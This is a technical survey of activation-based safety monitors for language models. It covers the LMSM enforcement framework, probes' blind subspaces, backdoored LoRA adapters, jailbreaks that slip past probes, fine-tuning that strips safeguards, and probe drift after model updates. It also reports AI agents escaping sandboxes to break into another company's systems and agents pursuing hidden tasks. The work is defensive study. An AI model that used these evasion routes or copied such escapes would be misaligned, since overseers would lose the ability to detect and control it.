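Requests can also escape monitoring under heavy load. DMI-Lib, the capture tool by Yu and colleagues, has a mode that drops observations to keep the model running. One of the built-in strategies for this mode first drops observations of the most recently added requests, because older requests will probably finish sooner. This makes sense for collecting complete records, but it weakens a security monitor, since a user who can flood the service may be able to make a new request more likely to go unobserved.

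Large models also run on several GPUs. If the operator splits the activations among them, each GPU captures only its own part, and another program has to join the parts. The earlier activation (2, −1, 0.5) had a score of 1.0. If the record with the first entry goes missing, the score becomes −0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −2, or 0.12 after the sigmoid, and the monitor clearly passes an activation it would probably have flagged.

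The plug-in by Ko and colleagues analyses the captured activations only if the caller requests it, after the model has generated its answer. This suits research and after-the-fact review, but the plug-in does not hold the answer back until the analysis is done, so even a correct score can arrive too late to block the answer.

### Separating the detector from the system that applies it

Zhang and colleagues built Language Model Security Modules (LMSM) to solve these problems once for any detector, rather than separately for every probe. They published it in August 2026 and revised it in November. They took the design from Linux Security Modules, a framework that places fixed hooks in the core of the Linux operating system and lets administrators load modules that determine what to deny.

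In LMSM, a backend turns activations into named numbers, such as a probe's score or the value of a sparse-autoencoder feature. A policy lists the numbers it needs, the points at which to evaluate them, and the action to take when they pass a threshold. Everything else is shared code with three duties:

- request association: each piece of evidence and each decision stays with the request it came from;
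- execution of the declared policy: every observation and evaluation that the policy calls for takes place;
- authorised release: output reaches the user only as the decision allows.

This division puts mediation correctness and policy effectiveness in different parts of the software. The shared code's three duties don't depend on what a number means, so engineers can test that code with a poor detector as well as with a good one. Policy effectiveness depends on the backend and its thresholds. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their probes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with transcoder features from the same layer, the shared code stayed the same.

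The separation is safe only if no rule can cancel another. LMSM therefore allows a rule to refuse or stop a request but never to grant permission, and adding a rule can only make a policy stricter. If several rules trigger together, the operator's priority order determines which action applies.

Before the engine accepts requests, LMSM checks that each activation the policy needs comes from the right part of the model and has the right length, that each capture ran while the engine was starting, and that LMSM supports the engine's settings. If any check fails, LMSM reports which one and does not start. LMSM also adds the capture settings to the key under which vLLM stores compiled models, so that vLLM does not reuse an older compiled version that lacks the capture.

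### One request through LMSM

Suppose a user asks Qwen3-4B how to break into a company's network. The operator has installed 15 probes that read the input to the MLP of layer 24, one for each kind of forbidden content. The policy has a checkpoint schedule, so the monitor applies it once, after the model generates token 64.

When the engine admits a request, LMSM assigns it an empty slot in GPU memory for its evidence and decisions. The slot is tied to the request's identifier, so it stays the same if the engine moves the request to another row. LMSM frees the slot when the request ends.

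The engine then processes the prompt and may reuse cached results for the first part. vLLM always computes the prompt's last token, so under these settings LMSM gets its evidence about the prompt from that token. Attention carries information there from earlier tokens, but a probe that reads only the last token cannot detect anything that attention did not carry over.

LMSM reads activations by replacing the MLP's code with a version that first copies the batch's activations into a fixed buffer and writes the current step number into another. Both writes are GPU operations at fixed addresses, so the CUDA graph includes them and every replay repeats them. A small GPU program then compares the step number with the CPU's expected value. Without this check, a failed capture would be hard to notice, because the probes would score the previous step's activations, still in the buffer, as if they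 were new.

As the model answers, LMSM summarises the activations for tokens 1 to 32 and for tokens 33 to 64. After token 64, it combines these summaries with the evidence from the prompt and compares each of the 15 scores with its threshold. If the score for cyberattacks passes its threshold, LMSM records a refusal and can force the next token to be the one that ends the answer, which saves the compute needed to generate text that nobody will read.

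All this time LMSM has kept an execution record of the observations that arrived and the evaluations that ran. When the request ends, LMSM gives it one of three outcomes, checked in this order:

1. Execution failed: the engine processed a token without the required observation, or generation passed an evaluation point and the evaluation did not run.
2. Not reached: the answer ended before an evaluation point.
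3. Completed: everything the policy called for took place.

The release gate has been holding the whole response. This request completed with a decision to refuse, so the gate discards the text and sends a fixed refusal message. If the answer had ended at token 40, the outcome would have been "not reached", and the gate would have released or refused the answer according to a choice the operator made in advance. If a capture had failed at token 20, the user would have received the fixed refusal whatever the scores were, because the gate fails closed, meaning that it withholds the output when the check breaks. By contrast, a program in the supervisor state of GCOS III had unlimited access because no check applied to it.

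### Tests of the mediation

To test whether evidence could leak between requests, Zhang and colleagues submitted each of 852 prompts twice and capped the answers at 512 tokens, so that requests kept entering and leaving the batch. They did this in each of 22 runs, varying the schedule, batch size and arrival pattern. In each of the 14 runs with probes, the engine reused the rows of finished requests more than 1,500 times. Across all 37,488 request executions, no evidence, state or decision reached another request.

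The other tests covered execution and release:

| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start LMSM with unsupported settings | 11 configurations | It refused to start every time |
| Remove the capture after startup | 384 requests | All received the fixed refusal |
| Drop a single observation | 32 requests | All received the fixed refusal |
| Evaluate the same requests on the GPU and on the CPU | 128 requests | Same decisions |
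| Ask for answers of one or two sentences | 5,704 requests | LMSM marked exactly the right ones as not reached |
| Compare releases with decisions for transcoder and sparse-autoencoder policies | 7,668 requests | Every release matched its decision |

The researchers had to bypass the startup check for the second and third tests because it would have caught some of the faults first. All 416 requests failed closed, and the requests running alongside them kept their state. The researchers introduced only faults they had thought of, and Anderson's panel would have wanted an argument that covered other faults too.

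Zhang and colleagues tested how much the bookkeeping matters with an ablation, which removes part of a system to learn what it contributes. They kept the probes and rules unchanged, but stored each request's state under its batch row and stopped clearing the state when a new request arrived. With an anytime schedule, which evaluates after every token and acts as soon as a score passes its threshold, 904 of 1,704 decisions changed. In 878 of these, LMSM had refused a request from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts, and the altered version released the response.

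Ordinary batching caused the fault in this test without any attack, and a more accurate probe would not have prevented it. A developer who evaluates a probe on stored activations, as most research on probes does, would not find this fault.

Under the checkpoint schedule, the same change mixed up request state and left observations or evaluations missing from the execution records, so LMSM refused the affected requests. No check under the anytime schedule detected the change. LMSM counts the observations in its execution record without reading their values, so the record can reveal that an observation is missing but generally not that an observation belongs to another request. Under the anytime schedule, matching observations to the right requests depends on the code that stores state by request, so that code belongs in the trusted computing base.

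### Identical requests with different decisions

The duplicate prompts also showed a difference between probes and access matrices. With vLLM's default GPU operations, the probe policies made different decisions on the two copies of a prompt in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs. Arithmetic rounding in a forward pass depends slightly on which other requests share the batch. These tiny differences can push a score across a threshold or change a generated token and, with it, the rest of the answer.

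This was not an error under the definition of mediation correctness, since every decision used evidence from its own request. But an access matrix gives the same result for user B's request to read the payroll file however many other people are using the machine. A user whose prompt scores near a probe's threshold has some reason to send it again, because the decision might change.

vLLM has a batch-invariant mode that removes the dependence on other requests, and with it all 5,964 pairs of duplicates received matching decisions. At the time of the tests this mode worked for Qwen3-4B but not for Gemma-3-4B, the other model in the study. An operator who wants reproducible decisions therefore cannot yet have them on every model.

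### The cost of running the check

Anderson warned against suspending checks for programs that need to be fast. Operators of language models face the same temptation, but they have little speed to gain by turning LMSM off. To keep the amount of work equal, Zhang and colleagues had each model generate exactly 256 tokens per request and had LMSM evaluate its policy without taking action. With vLLM's default optimisations on, every backend kept at least 96.4% of the engine's normal throughput.

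The probes slowed larger models less, because the probes' work stays about the same while the model's increases. On Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a checkpoint policy kept 98.6% to 99.4% of throughput with 32 requests at a time. The probes in this test had made-up weights, which is fine for measuring speed.

Simpler designs reduced throughput far more. With a Python hook, which forces the engine into eager mode, the same checkpoint policy left 35% to 49% of throughput. Computing transcoder features on the CPU left 22% with 128 requests at a time, and computing sparse-autoencoder features there left 17%, because the GPU had to wait for the CPU at every feature. LMSM avoids most of this work by computing only the features named in its rules, which for the transcoder are 15 out of 163,840.

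Yu and colleagues measured an early version of Ko and colleagues' plug-in in May 2026, before the release of the version that works with recorded graphs. At one request per second, the plug-in made users wait 10 to 15 times as long for the first token. The benchmark copied every layer's activations to the CPU, which is more than a single probe needs, but an operator who tried such a tool would still have had good reason to turn it off.

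Users would also notice a delay that throughput does not measure. The gate holds the whole response, so they see nothing until the model has finished, whereas most chatbots display text as they generate it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the gate could release each token once the evaluations covering it have finished. A later refusal could not then withdraw text the user has already read.

### Where the guarantee ends

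LMSM provides mediation correctness only in configurations that pass its startup check, and large services often use others. It does not support speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them in one pass. To support this, a monitor would have to discard the evidence from rejected tokens. LMSM also supports none of the usual ways of spreading a model over several GPUs. *Foundry* (2026) reports that a single serving instance of some models now uses hundreds of GPUs, so LMSM in its present form cannot protect the largest models. The design does not seem to rule out multi-GPU support, since DMI-Lib already tags each captured piece with the GPU it came from, but someone still has to build and test it.

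A narrower policy can also satisfy the definition of mediation correctness while leaving most of an answer unchecked. In the tests of how well LMSM stops harmful output, Qwen3-4B could write up to 16,384 tokens, including its reasoning. The checkpoint policy evaluates only once, at token 64, which is less than 0.5% of the maximum length and would often fall within the opening lines of the reasoning. If nothing has triggered by then, LMSM follows the policy and releases the remaining tokens.

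Zhang and colleagues treat the choice of schedule as a matter of policy, separate from mediation. That is consistent with their definition, but Anderson's requirement is stricter. If the controlled operation is the release of a token, a reference monitor has to check every token, and only the anytime schedule does so. On HarmBench, however, more attacks succeeded against the anytime policy (5.5%) than against the checkpoint policy (3.3%).

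The study also covers only single-turn requests, not conversations. LMSM deletes a request's state when the request ends, and a chatbot normally sends each new message as a new request. The new prompt includes the earlier messages, but not the evidence LMSM gathered while the model was answering them. If a user spread a harmful task over ten harmless-looking messages, LMSM would run ten separate checks, and nobody has measured how well it handles that.

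LMSM also depends on a trustworthy operator and serving engine, since anyone who controls the engine can remove the gate. Zhang and colleagues suggest running the gate and storing its records in trusted hardware, which would let a provider show users which policy a response had passed.

### Coverage across an organisation

LMSM's startup check prevents an engine from running with a broken monitor, but it has no effect on engines where LMSM isn't installed. A company that develops models runs them in many places besides its public product, including coding agents for its own staff, safety evaluations, research experiments, and reinforcement learning (training in which a grader scores large numbers of the model's answers or actions). Each may use its own engine with its own settings.

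In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). This is OpenAI's judgement in hindsight. The system reads a model's written reasoning, not its activations, but an activation monitor would not have helped either if it had been switched off.

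Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) examined the company's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, with access to internal code, documentation and staff. It found gaps in coverage, including in reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI has since said that it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR, the research group that published the review, has not evaluated this claim, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the current internal system, which has four layers. The first consists of activation probes, and the others are a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. The company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as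 capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

That coverage is much wider, but it is still limited to models that someone has judged capable enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also assigns different safeguards to different stages, with sandboxes for research and close monitoring for internal deployment. Coverage under such a scheme depends on people classifying each run correctly before it starts.

In Anderson's design, a program could reach memory only through the hardware's descriptors, so no one had to remember to switch the hardware on. For language models, the nearest equivalent would be to control access to the weights. A storage system could decrypt them only for an engine that has passed a check like LMSM's, so an engine without a monitor could not load the model. As long as staff can copy the weights to any machine with enough GPUs, they can run the model unmonitored on an ordinary installation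 of vLLM, bypassing both the startup check and the release gate.

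## What a linear monitor cannot see in the activations

A monitor that runs on every token can still miss most of what each activation contains. A linear probe on GPT-2 reduces the 768 numbers in an activation to one score, so many different activations get the same score.

Take the earlier probe with w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5, which gave the activation h = (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 1.0. Add the change d = (4, 0, 3). The activation becomes (6, −1, 3.5), and its score is

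9 − 0.5 − 7 − 0.5 = 1.0

The score stays the same because w · d = 6 + 0 − 6 = 0. Doubling or reversing d makes no difference. The change (1, −3, 0) also leaves the score at 1.0, as does any linear combination of it and d. These combinations form a plane, which is the probe's blind subspace.

A linear monitor can also compute several weighted sums at once. If the weights of each sum form one row of a matrix M, the monitor's reading of h is the list of numbers Mh. Its blind subspace is the set of all changes d with Md = 0, and for any such change

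M(h + d) = Mh + Md = Mh

If two activations give the same Mh, every later step of the monitor gives the same result for both, whether that step is a sigmoid, a threshold or a large neural network. Many nonlinear probes also have a blind subspace, because they begin by multiplying the activation by a matrix. If a network's first layer has 256 units and its input is an activation of 4,096 numbers, its blind subspace has at least 3,840 dimensions.

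### Counting the unread directions

Each weighted sum lets the monitor read one independent direction. A single linear probe on GPT-2 reads one of 768 and leaves 767 unread.

Some monitors read attention instead. An attention head computes three short vectors from each token's activation: a query, a key and a value. How well one token's query matches another's key determines how much information moves from the second token to the first, and the second token's value is that information. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) studies a monitor that reads the queries and keys of one head. In GPT-2 each has 64 numbers, so the monitor reads 128 of the activation's 768 directions and leaves 640 unread. The head computes values with a separate matrix, so a change to an activation can leave the attention pattern unchanged and still alter the information the head moves.

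This result has two limits. First, GPT-2 rescales each activation before a head reads it, and the count of 640 applies to the rescaled vector. A change to the residual stream also affects the scale, so it may still show up in the reading. Second, the result covers only the monitored head. Other heads may read the same change and shift their attention, which a monitor on those heads could detect.

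### When an unread change matters

A change in the monitor's blind subspace matters only if it lies outside the blind subspace of some later component. Every matrix in the model has a blind subspace, and *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) measures how far particular positions in the activation fall into directions that have almost no effect on a matrix's output. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), each attention head can read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream.

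There may be few directions of this kind. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of directions, at several layers of a Llama and a Qwen model, have no measurable effect on the output. It bases this estimate on a count of the directions in which activations barely varied over 200 ordinary prompts. That count doesn't show how later layers would respond if the activations were pushed in those directions.

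A model can depend heavily on just a few directions. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gave GPT-2 a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better the model predicted the copy. Deleting two chosen directions out of 768 throughout the model destroyed 92.3% of that improvement, while deleting two random directions destroyed 0.2%. Deleting the chosen pair also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so those directions were not used only for copying. A monitor could read 766 directions and still miss the two that matter, so the danger depends more on which directions it leaves unread than on how many.

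### Adapters that read only what the monitor reads

Dahlem and Vieira consider LoRA adapters made for public models by publishers the operator does not trust. Such an adapter changes the map that computes a layer's values, and this change might depend on something the monitor cannot read.

On GPT-2, measuring how much of an adapter lies in the monitor's blind subspace does not distinguish a published backdoor attack from benign adapters. With 640 of the model's 768 directions unread, the attack's trigger direction had 88% of its norm in the blind subspace. A benign adapter that Dahlem and Vieira trained also had 88%, and a published adapter for following instructions had 87%. A random adapter had 91%, as expected, because a random vector has on average 640/768 of its squared norm in the blind subspace, and the square root of that is 0.91.

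Their remedy is to restrict what an adapter can read. Call the adapter's update V. It is inert towards the blind subspace if Vd = 0 whenever Md = 0, meaning that it ignores everything the monitor ignores. This holds exactly when

V = CM for some matrix C

If V = CM and Md = 0, then Vd = C(Md) = 0, so V is inert. Conversely, suppose V is inert. Two activations with the same reading differ by a vector in the blind subspace, so V gives the same output for both. The output of V therefore depends only on the reading, and because V and M are linear, V = CM for some matrix C.

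In the small probe above, M has the single row (1.5, 0.5, −2). The update V = (3, 1, −4) is twice that row, and it maps the change (4, 0, 3) to 12 + 0 − 12 = 0. The update (1, 0, 0) is not a multiple of the row, and it maps the same change to 4.

A LoRA update is a product of two small matrices, V = BA, where A is applied to the activation and B maps the result to the output. The publisher sets A = KM and trains K without constraints. Then V = (BK)M, which has the required form for any B. The publisher can prove this with a zero-knowledge certificate, without disclosing A.

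The restriction applies to the adapter, not the public model. If V₀ is the model's original value map, then (V₀ + V)d = V₀d for every d in the blind subspace, so the model still responds as before to changes the monitor does not read. A small adapter could not remove this response entirely. An adapter of rank 8 can cancel it in at most eight independent directions, and on GPT-2 the whole layer's original map responds to all 640 independent directions in the blind subspace.

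### How much more the monitor would have to read

An operator who wants to reduce that remaining response has to read more directions. Dahlem and Vieira work out that the operator should first add the directions to which the original value map responds most strongly. They then survey every layer and query head of eight public models. The table gives the number of directions an operator has to read, beyond one head's queries and keys, before the layer's strongest response to an unread change falls to a tenth of its original size.

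| Model | Unread directions | Extra directions needed (median head) | Share of unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 640 | 533 | 83% |
| SmolLM2 | 1,920 | 1,518 | 79% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 768 | 128 | 17% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1,280 | 256 | 20% |
| Qwen 3B | 1,792 | 256 | 14% |
| Qwen 7B | 3,328 | 512 | 15% |
| Llama 1B | 1,920 | 512 | 27% |
| Llama 3B | 2,816 | 1,024 | 36% |

The six models with low shares use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. The value map of the smallest Qwen model therefore outputs only 128 numbers, so it can respond to at most 128 independent directions. Once the monitor reads all of those directions, changes it does not read have no effect on the value map's output. In GPT-2 and SmolLM2, every head has its own values, so their value maps respond to far more directions.

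These figures cover only the value map of the same layer. The MLP and all later layers also read the residual stream, so a direction that the value map discards may still affect their outputs. ServeGuard does not cover updates to the MLP or to the other attention matrices.

Restricting adapters barely reduced their performance. Dahlem and Vieira trained adapters for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow instructions, and let them read 25%, 50% or 75% of the directions. They compared three monitors: one reads the directions to which the value map responds most strongly, another reads one head's queries and keys plus the best extra directions, and the third reads random directions. In all nine combinations, the restricted adapters achieved at least 98% of an unrestricted adapter's improvement.

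The monitors differed greatly in what they left uncovered. The next table shows the original model's strongest response to unread changes, relative to its response with no monitoring:

| Monitor | 25% read | 50% read | 75% read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest-response directions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One head's queries and keys, plus extras | 43% | 0 | 0 |
| Random directions | 89% | 76% | 60% |

The 43% is consistent with the survey. A quarter of this model's 896 directions is 224, which leaves 96 extra directions after the head's own 128, fewer than the 128 extra the model needs. An operator who chose a monitor by how well adapters perform under it would see almost no difference between the best monitor and the random one. A second instruction task showed the same pattern, but both tasks were modest and used one small model. Harder tasks might require an adapter to use more directions.

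An adapter that satisfies the condition can still misbehave through directions that the monitor does read. Dahlem and Vieira showed this with an inert adapter whose effect on the output was seven times larger for a chosen trigger prompt than for other prompts. The monitor's reading contained evidence of this, but the monitor would still have had to detect it.

### Unread directions and missed attacks

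The geometry shows that a linear monitor's coverage is incomplete, but experiments are needed to find out whether attacks go undetected for this reason. Doda (2026) tested this in *Before the Last Token* on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using probes trained on plain harmful and benign prompts. The probes read 64 directions of the activation at the prompt's last token. They caught about 95% of plain harmful requests, but 64% to 87% of the same requests wrapped in jailbreak templates (text designed to get around a model's safeguards).

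Doda then took the average difference between the missed jailbreaks and benign prompts, and calculated how much of its squared length the probe could read. This was 2.4% to 3.5%, which left 96% to 98% in the blind subspace. A large unread share is normal even for a probe that works. By the same measure, the probes could read only 9% to 13% of the difference between plain harmful and benign prompts, which they had learned to detect, and that was enough to catch 95% of the plain harmful prompts. The missed jailbreaks differ in that the readable share was much smaller.

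Reading too few directions does not fully explain why the probes miss jailbreaks. When Doda widened the probes from 64 directions to 1,024, detection of jailbreaks rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama and from 86.9% to 87.6% on Mistral, but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo. A wider probe still has to learn which directions matter from its training examples, and the examples used here contained no jailbreaks.

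Models also store the same information in many directions at once, so a probe that is blind to some of them can often still read it. In a minimal example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), the activation is h = (y, y), and a probe that reads only the first entry is blind to the second but can still recover y. In a small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, Jiang deleted the direction that a probe had found and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was as accurate as the old one. With activations of 128 numbers, Jiang often had to delete close to 100 directions, and even then some new probes beat guessing.

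A monitor does not need to read every copy as long as the copies agree. They could stop agreeing if, for example, an input or an adapter changed the second entry of h but not the first. The monitor would then report the old y while a later layer that reads the second entry used the new one. Reading every linear copy would take many directions, and Jiang notes that a quantity may also remain in a nonlinear form that no linear probe can read.

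### Reading more layers, tokens and directions

An operator can remove the blind subspace at any one layer by recording the whole activation. M is then the identity matrix, and Md = 0 only if d = 0. This requires moving and storing far more data, and a classifier still has to reduce the activation to a decision. If that classifier is a single weighted sum, changes along 767 independent directions again have no effect on its output.

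Reading more layers helps in a different way. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of all layers into one long vector and apply a linear probe to it. About 1.4% of stored jailbreaks got past this probe, and probes on fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe is still one weighted sum, so it leaves even more directions unread than a probe on one layer, but a change it cannot read at layer 20 affects later layers and may become readable there. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier model.

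Reading more tokens causes more false alarms unless the monitor combines their scores well. In every missed jailbreak where Doda could locate the original harmful request, the probe detected the request at its own tokens, but the signal had faded by the last token. Taking the highest score over all tokens caught every jailbreak but also flagged every prompt in XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model of how the activations develop over the prompt caught 97% to 98% of jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of XSTest. Doda offers this model as a diagnostic tool and has not tested it against attackers who know about it.

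Another option is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Kramár and colleagues found a way to run one during generation without redoing the whole calculation for each new token.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared narrow and wide probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden task alongside their normal work. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and read the activations around the answer. On Kimi K3, a large open model, an average of linear probes that each read one layer and one token had an AUROC of 0.89, while two designs that combined six layers and many tokens reached 0.98. But on the other larger models, all the designs scored within 0.05 of each other, so reading more layers and tokens does not always help much.

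Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a problem in real use. They compared detection rates at thresholds that flag 1% of harmless steps. At that rate, an honest agent that takes 100 steps sets off one false alarm on average.

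## Whether the monitor survives fine-tuning

What a probe's readings mean depends on the model's weights, which developers often change. They fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions, reasons at length or suits one customer. A monitor can then fail in several unrelated ways. Someone who holds the weights may run the model without the probe. Training may weaken a safeguard built into the weights. An ordinary update may also shift the activations that an unchanged probe reads.

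### Running the model without the probe

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run them on their own machine with an ordinary serving engine, which doesn't load the probe. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) says that such external safeguards can be well worth releasing with a model, but that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them.

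In Anderson's terms, this user is both the subject whose requests the monitor should check and the administrator who decides whether to run it, so a better probe would not help. If a hospital hosts the same open model for its staff and stops them from changing the weights or the inference engine, the monitor works against the staff, but not against the hospital's own administrators.

The developer also cannot correct a mistake after releasing an open model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

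### Safeguards in the weights

A refusal circuit or a trained observer is harder to leave out, because it comes with the weights. But it acts only while the model runs. Fine-tuning software runs the model on some examples, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the result, and writes new weights to memory. Nothing the model computes during a forward pass can block that write.

The inlined monitors of Erlingsson and Schneider had the same limit. They stopped a program from altering its own code while it ran, but the operating system's file permissions had to stop anyone from editing the program's file on disk. A safeguard in the weights likewise depends on whatever controls write access to the weights. Where nothing does, developers can only make tampering harder. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough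 data.

Researchers usually measure how much fine-tuning a defence withstands in training steps, each of which updates the weights once. Fine-tuning undid earlier safety training within dozens of steps. Developers of newer defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best of them lasted only several hundred steps in tests by other researchers.

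*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested 21 open models against the same nine kinds of tampering, searching 40 training configurations for the most damaging one of each kind. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. An attempt counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, because an attacker has little use for a model that has lost its abilities. In the worst case, every model scored above 0.74, including five with published defences. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, did no better in a smaller trial.

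In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start by removing text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, from the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They compared this with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the originals. CRL, in the table below, is a variant of circuit breaking. TAR trains a model against simulated tampering, and Booster is meant to reduce the effect of harmful training examples.

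| Defence | Source | Training it faced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | Hossain and colleagues | Full search | Average harm score of 0.85, the same as with no defence |
| TAR | Hossain and colleagues | Full search | Worst harm score 0.12 lower, but MMLU-Pro fell from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering |
| Booster, with tuned settings | Hossain and colleagues | At most 64 steps, 2% harmful data | Harm score of 0.07 instead of 0.56 on Qwen3-8B; at least 0.82 at full strength |
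| Circuit breaking | O'Brien and colleagues | Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text | Quickly lost its effect |
| Data filtering | O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens of biology text | Tested knowledge stayed low, with no observed loss of other abilities |

Data filtering did best, withstanding 10,000 steps of training, more than ten times the amount that defeated the post-training safeguards in the same study. Those steps took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, so the study does not show what a well-funded attacker could do.

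Filtering also can't serve as a monitor, because it works by keeping knowledge out of the model, not by checking requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous biological information when the prompt supplied it. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering can durably remove knowledge of a whole technical field but is much less effective at shaping tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. They leave open whether it can work for abilities closely tied to useful ones. Attacking computer networks, for example, is closely tied to defending them, so a developer worried about cyberattacks would probably still need a monitor.

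### A probe that nobody touched

A company that hosts its own model can keep outsiders away from the weights and the probe, but its own updates may still undermine the probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this on four base models, each with two successors. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning on 800,000 samples curated with its stronger model R1.

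Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, which pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Both kinds contain alarming words, so a probe cannot succeed just by spotting them. Each probe read the activations of one layer, averaged over a prompt's last eight tokens. Tsatsos tested the probes on types of prompt absent from their training data, then applied them unchanged to the two successors.

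Tsatsos also measured how far the representation had moved. Each model's "safety direction" runs from its average activation for safe prompts to its average for unsafe ones. The table gives the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's.

| Base model | AUROC on base | AUROC on distilled model | Angle | AUROC on chat model | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
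| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from OR-Bench, an independent set, it ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Some scores rose because unsafe and safe prompts were slightly easier to tell apart in the successors. The study was small, with 450 prompts in XSTest, and its results don't rule out a loss of 0.045 or somewhat more for one distilled model.

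Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and distillation rotated them about as much as it rotated the safety direction.

### What a rotation of 35 degrees does

Let u be a vector of length 1 along the old safety direction, and u′ a vector of length 1 along the new one, 35° away. Then

u′ = cos 35° · u + sin 35° · v ≈ 0.82 u + 0.57 v

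where v has length 1 and is at right angles to u. A probe that reads along u picks up the 0.82 and nothing of the 0.57. If the average unsafe and safe prompts are 10 units apart in the successor, they are 8.2 units apart along the old direction. If each group also scatters equally in all directions, the scatter along u is the same as along u′, so the probe keeps 82% of the separation relative to the scatter.

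Losing 18% of the separation costs surprisingly little AUROC. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and d is the distance between their averages in standard deviations, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A probe trained directly on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to d ≈ 2.09. Taking 82% of that gives d ≈ 1.71 and an AUROC of about 0.887. The old probe in fact scored 0.897.

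On all four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that effectively don't affect the probe's output. On the chat models, the probes kept more than predicted in some cases and less in others. The angle was a poor guide to the change in AUROC, so an operator has to test the probe itself to know whether it still works.

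### Why a threshold can fail when the ranking survives

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds the same amount to every score, AUROC stays the same, but a fixed threshold may flag different inputs.

Suppose harmless prompts have scores with an average of 0, harmful prompts have an average of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. Now an update moves every score by one unit:

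| | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Every score up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Every score down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

Published models show changes of about this size. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a published successor. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its chat version raised the rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058.

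The only large drop in the share of harmful prompts the probe caught, from 73.8% to 36.5%, came when Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator could run this monitor for months without noticing the drop, because users wouldn't complain about missed attacks as they would about thousands of false alarms.

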